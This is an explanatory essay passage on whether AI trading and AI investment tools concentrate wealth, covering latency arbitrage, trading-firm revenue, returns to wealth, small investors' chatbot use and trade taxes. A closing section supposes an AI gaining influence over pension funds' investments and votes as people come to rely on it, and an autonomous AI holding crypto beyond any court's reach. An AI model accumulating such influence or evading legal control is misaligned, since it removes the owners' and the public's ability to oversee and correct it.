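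The world's listed companies were worth $151.9 trillion at the same date, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *New WFE Data* (2026). Weekly Echo's *Global Billionaire Wealth Reaches All-Time High In 2025* (2025) reports that the world's 2,919 billionaires owned $15.8 trillion. WSTS (2026), which compiles chip industry statistics, expects chip sales of about $1.66 trillion in 2026. The three leading trading firms had taken in more than $76 billion by the end of September, so a reasonable guess for the full year is about $100 billion.

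| | Amount | Compared with household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Latency arbitrage in shares, per year | $5 billion | 0.001% |
| Three leading trading firms' revenue, 2026 | about $100 billion | 0.02% |
| World chip sales, 2026 | $1.66 trillion | 0.3% |
| Billionaires' wealth, 2025 | $15.8 trillion | 3% |
| World stock market, end of 2025 | $152 trillion | 29% |
| Household wealth, end of 2025 | $518 trillion | 100% |

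The chip figure covers sales rather than profits, and includes chips for phones and cars. Even if chip companies kept only a fifth of those sales as profit, their profit would be more than three times the trading firms' revenue.

Suppose an AI trader pays no costs or taxes and its owner saves everything. Suppose also that its yearly profit and its savings grow as fast as the world's wealth, so that growth doesn't affect its share. It would then own these shares of household wealth:

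| Yearly profit | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (all latency arbitrage in shares) | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| $100 billion (as much as the three leading firms) | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| $338 billion (correctly predicts an average move of 2% in every share, every day) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The AI would need to make about $520 billion a year for ten years to own 1% of the world's wealth. The imagined trader that starts with $1 million and makes 2% a day would reach that share in about three years, but only if nothing limited its profit.

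Still, 0.2% of the world's wealth is about $1 trillion. UBS counts 19 people with more than $100 billion, and the owner of the second AI in the table would reach that level in about a year. An AI that made $1 trillion a year would accumulate in a decade nearly two thirds as much wealth as all the world's billionaires had in 2025. A fortune can give its owner a great deal of political influence even if it is too small to change the global distribution of wealth.

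### A few owners and many payers

The leading trading firms are private, so most of their profit goes to a small number of people. Jane Street made $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If 250 owners (a made-up number) had shared that equally, each would have gained about $41 million, compared with $10,300 each for a million shareholders.

Even so, finance has produced only a small part of the world's wealth inequality so far. Billionaires whose money comes from financial services had $2.3 trillion, according to The European's *Global billionaire wealth hits record as relocation and inheritance accelerate, UBS finds*. That is about 0.4% of global household wealth. Presumably much of it belongs to bankers, fund managers and crypto founders.

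The money comes mostly from investors and slower trading firms, and each loses little. If shareholders alone supplied the three firms' $100 billion, they would pay about $65 a year for every $100,000 of shares. Their actual cost is lower, because the firms also trade bonds, currencies and commodities, and some of their revenue comes from investments that rose in value. Rich people own most of the shares, so they pay most of this cost in dollars. But the money still moves from a very large group to a very small one, which concentrates wealth slightly.

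Trading also became cheaper for investors when computers replaced human dealers. US exchanges quoted prices in eighths of a dollar until 1997 and have used cents since 2001. With a spread of an eighth on a $50 share, someone who bought $10,000 of shares paid $12.50 more than the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. With a spread of one cent, the same purchase costs $1 more than the midpoint. If latency arbitrage costs as much as it did in London, it reduces this $11.50 saving by about 50 cents.

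Automation explains only part of the fall in trading costs, since the change from eighths to cents was partly a change in the rules. Aquilina and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors therefore gained a lot when computers replaced people, but probably much less from later increases in speed.

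### Do richer people earn higher returns?

If rich investors can buy better AI, they may earn a higher return on each dollar than other investors do. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) measured how returns vary with wealth, using tax records for everyone in Norway from 2004 to 2015. Norway taxes wealth, so its records show what people own as well as what they earn. Banks and other institutions supply most of the data, which makes it much more reliable than a survey.

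Fagereng and colleagues found that the average yearly return was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th. Picking shares has little to do with this gap. People at the 10th percentile owe more than they own, and the researchers subtract interest payments from returns before dividing by assets. Someone with $5,000 in the bank earning nothing who pays $1,000 a year in loan interest therefore has a return of −20%. High returns from private businesses widen the gap at the top.

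The figures for financial wealth, such as bank deposits and shares, are more relevant to AI trading. When Fagereng and colleagues ranked people by financial wealth alone, the average annual return after inflation rose from −0.44% at the 10th percentile to 1.15% at the 90th, a gap of only 1.6 percentage points. Over 30 years, $100 would shrink to $88 at the lower return and grow to $141 at the higher one.

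Part of that gap exists because banks pay higher interest on larger deposits. When the researchers assumed that everyone earned the same on deposits and bonds, the gap became much smaller but did not disappear. Richer people also take more risk, and an earlier study by Bach, Calvet and Sodini attributed their higher returns mostly to that risk. Fagereng and colleagues found that richer people still did better when returns were adjusted for volatility. Some people also earned persistently more than others on insured bank deposits, where risk can't be the reason.

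Information can favour the rich because it costs the same however much someone invests. Suppose research costs $10,000 a year and adds one percentage point to an investor's return. Someone investing $10 million gains $100,000 from it, while someone investing $100,000 gains $1,000, which is less than the research costs. The research is worth buying only for people who invest more than $1 million. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the research becomes worth buying for anyone who invests more than $10,000.

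### When everyone's tools improve

Cheaper information may not narrow the gap between investors. *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2015) models investors with a limited capacity to learn what an asset will be worth. An investor with capacity K reduces the uncertainty about an asset (the variance of its possible values) to a fraction e^(−2K) of what it was. For the same expected gain, an investor facing half the variance takes a position twice as large.

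Kacperczyk and colleagues gave sophisticated investors ten times the capacity of the others, then let both groups' capacity grow by 9.7% a year for 11 years. The formula gives these results:

| | At the start | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed by a sophisticated investor | 70% | 96% |
| Uncertainty removed by an unsophisticated investor | 11% | 28% |
| Sophisticated investor's position, as a multiple of the other's | 2.9 | 19.6 |

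Both groups' tools improved by the same percentage, but the sophisticated investors pulled much further ahead. Their purchases also raised the prices of risky assets, which lowered everyone's returns on them. Less sophisticated investors responded by moving into safer assets. The published version, *Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (2019), also emphasises this shift.

AI's effect on wealth concentration depends a lot on whether it multiplies what investors can already do or adds the same amount for everyone. If both groups in the model gained the same amount of capacity, the multiple would stay at 2.9. A chatbot that gives everyone the same analysis is closer to this case, while an AI system whose performance depends on private data and computing power is closer to the case in the table.

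American data from 1989 to 2012 partly fit the model. Kacperczyk and colleagues classed mutual funds, hedge funds and similar professional investors as sophisticated, and investors outside the institutional records, including individuals, as unsophisticated. A dollar invested in 1989 grew to $5.32 in the sophisticated investors' portfolio and to $3.28 in the unsophisticated investors' portfolio. Capital income also became more unequal. Among households that invest, the richest tenth received 61 times as much capital income as the poorest half in 1989, and 129 times as much in 2013.

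But the sophisticated group's lead in yearly returns shrank from 3 percentage points before 2001 (13.4% against 10.4%) to 1.3 points afterwards (2.9% against 1.6%). The model also predicts a smaller lead, and attributes the growing inequality to the sophisticated group's share of the stock market, which doubled from 23% to 46%. Another possible explanation is that interest rates fell a great deal over these years, which hurt people who kept their savings in the bank. Also, many mutual fund customers are ordinary savers, so being in the "sophisticated" group is a poor measure of being rich.

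### Small investors with chatbots

Ordinary people already use AI to manage their money. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56% of British adults had used AI for this in the past year. Of those who used AI, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations.

Some evidence suggests that AI tools bring small investors closer to professionals. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that used AI to score how favourable company news was. Before ChatGPT's release, professional short sellers traded in line with these scores and small investors did not. Afterwards, small investors followed the scores more and short sellers followed them less. Small investors may still earn less than professionals from the same information, because prices may have moved by the time they buy. The same review also describes research finding that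 the more sophisticated funds gained the most from generative AI.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that language models can beat the market when people give them a structured method and repeatedly check their work. Without the checks, the models' errors led to unstable returns and costly mistakes. This is a particular problem for small investors, because someone who needs a chatbot to analyse a company's accounts may not notice its errors.

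AI could also encourage people to trade more. Suppose someone with $10,000 follows a chatbot's advice to replace all their shares every week, and each sale and each purchase costs 0.1%. They would pay about $20 a week, or more than $1,000 a year. The stockbroking app Robinhood now offers AI agents, and Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. The individual investors in Taiwan, who traded without AI, lost 3.8 percentage points a year by trading.

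The most valuable advice a chatbot could give investors might be to trade less. In the Norwegian data, households' shares returned 5.4 percentage points a year more than safe government debt, while the market as a whole returned 11.2 points more. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the difference to people buying near the peak and selling near the bottom in 2008–09. A chatbot that talked its users out of this could help them more than one that found underpriced shares, and it would not need to outperform professional traders.

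Small investors also have the advantage that their orders are too small to move prices. A strategy that earns 20% a year but works only on $100,000 would bring in $20,000, a large sum for most people but negligible for Jane Street. But AI also makes it cheaper for a large firm to run thousands of such strategies at once.

Starting a firm to compete with the leaders is much harder than using a chatbot. JP Morgan Asset Management, quoted by Hedgeweek, says that AI-assisted coding and rented computing have lowered the barriers for new fund managers. But Hedgeweek also reports that Xantium, a computer-driven fund, is due to split off from the hedge fund firm Tudor in early 2027 and start with a record $9 billion. In 2024, Dan Morillo, a former head of research at Citadel, gave another reason to doubt that AI will help newcomers compete. He said that "AI gives you the consensus", while traders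 make money from disagreeing with it.

### Owning the AI instead of trading with it

People can get much richer by owning the right companies than by trading their shares. Figures in Prokerala's *India's share in global market cap rises to one-year high* (2026) imply that the world's stock markets were worth about $159 trillion at the start of December 2026, nearly $12 trillion more than a year earlier. Without trading or predicting anything, someone who owned 1% of every listed company would have gained almost $120 billion, which is probably more than the three leading trading firms took in.

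AI is making some of these companies grow very quickly. WSTS expects chip sales to rise by about 108%, or about $860 billion, in 2026 and to reach about $2.1 trillion in 2027. Sales of memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge numbers, were up 305% in the second quarter.

If four equally good trading firms each spend $2 billion a year on computing to keep up with one another, none of them gets ahead, but their suppliers take in $8 billion. Competition that removes the profit from AI trading can therefore enrich the owners of chips and data centres. Jane Street pays billions for computing, but it has also made large gains on its stake in Anthropic.

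Rising share prices benefit the people who own shares. Average wealth per American adult is about $696,000, but the median is only $69,000, because a small number of very rich people raise the average. UBS found that average wealth rose notably in 2025 while median wealth fell in most markets. Billionaires' wealth rose nearly 25% in the year to April 2026. UBS doesn't say how much of this came from AI, and its 2025 billionaire report also gave record inheritances as a cause.

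### Wealth that an AI controls

The money an AI makes by trading belongs legally to whoever owns the account. If the AI makes $100 billion, statistics will show one very rich person or company, even though the owner may have little idea what the AI is doing with the money.

An AI could also control far more wealth than its owner has. Suppose 1,000 pension funds, each with $1 billion, let the same model choose their investments. The savers would still own the whole $1 trillion, so the distribution of wealth wouldn't change. But the model's choices would affect which companies can raise money cheaply, and might also determine how the funds vote on who runs those companies. Chatbots that advise millions of small investors could have a similar but weaker influence.

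An AI could gain influence this way if it were cheap and good enough for people to trust it, even if it didn't trade better than anyone else. Clients can take their money elsewhere, which limits the AI's power, but that would be harder if every alternative used the same model or if nobody remembered how to do the work without it.

An AI acting on its own in crypto would have full control of its money but no legal right to it. A court could not effectively order the AI to hand the money over, but exchanges, banks and sellers could refuse to deal with it.

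### What taxes would change

A tax on every trade would reduce fast traders' profits, but it would cost ordinary investors more than latency arbitrage does. The average race in London earned 1.66 basis points, so a tax of two basis points on each purchase would make most races unprofitable. Ordinary investors would pay the tax too, and they lose only half a basis point to latency arbitrage, although the government could spend the revenue.

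Britain already had a much larger tax when Aquilina and colleagues collected their data. It charges 0.5% on most purchases of British shares, which is 30 times the average profit from a race. Large British shares still had about one race a minute each, because the tax exempts many professional intermediaries. A government could remove the exemption, but market makers would then pay the tax too and widen their spreads to cover it.

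Taxes on capital income and wealth apply to owners whether or not they trade. In Norway, these taxes reduced the gap in returns between the 10th and 90th percentiles of net worth from 18 percentage points to 10. Part of the reduction came from people at the bottom, who can deduct interest on their debts.
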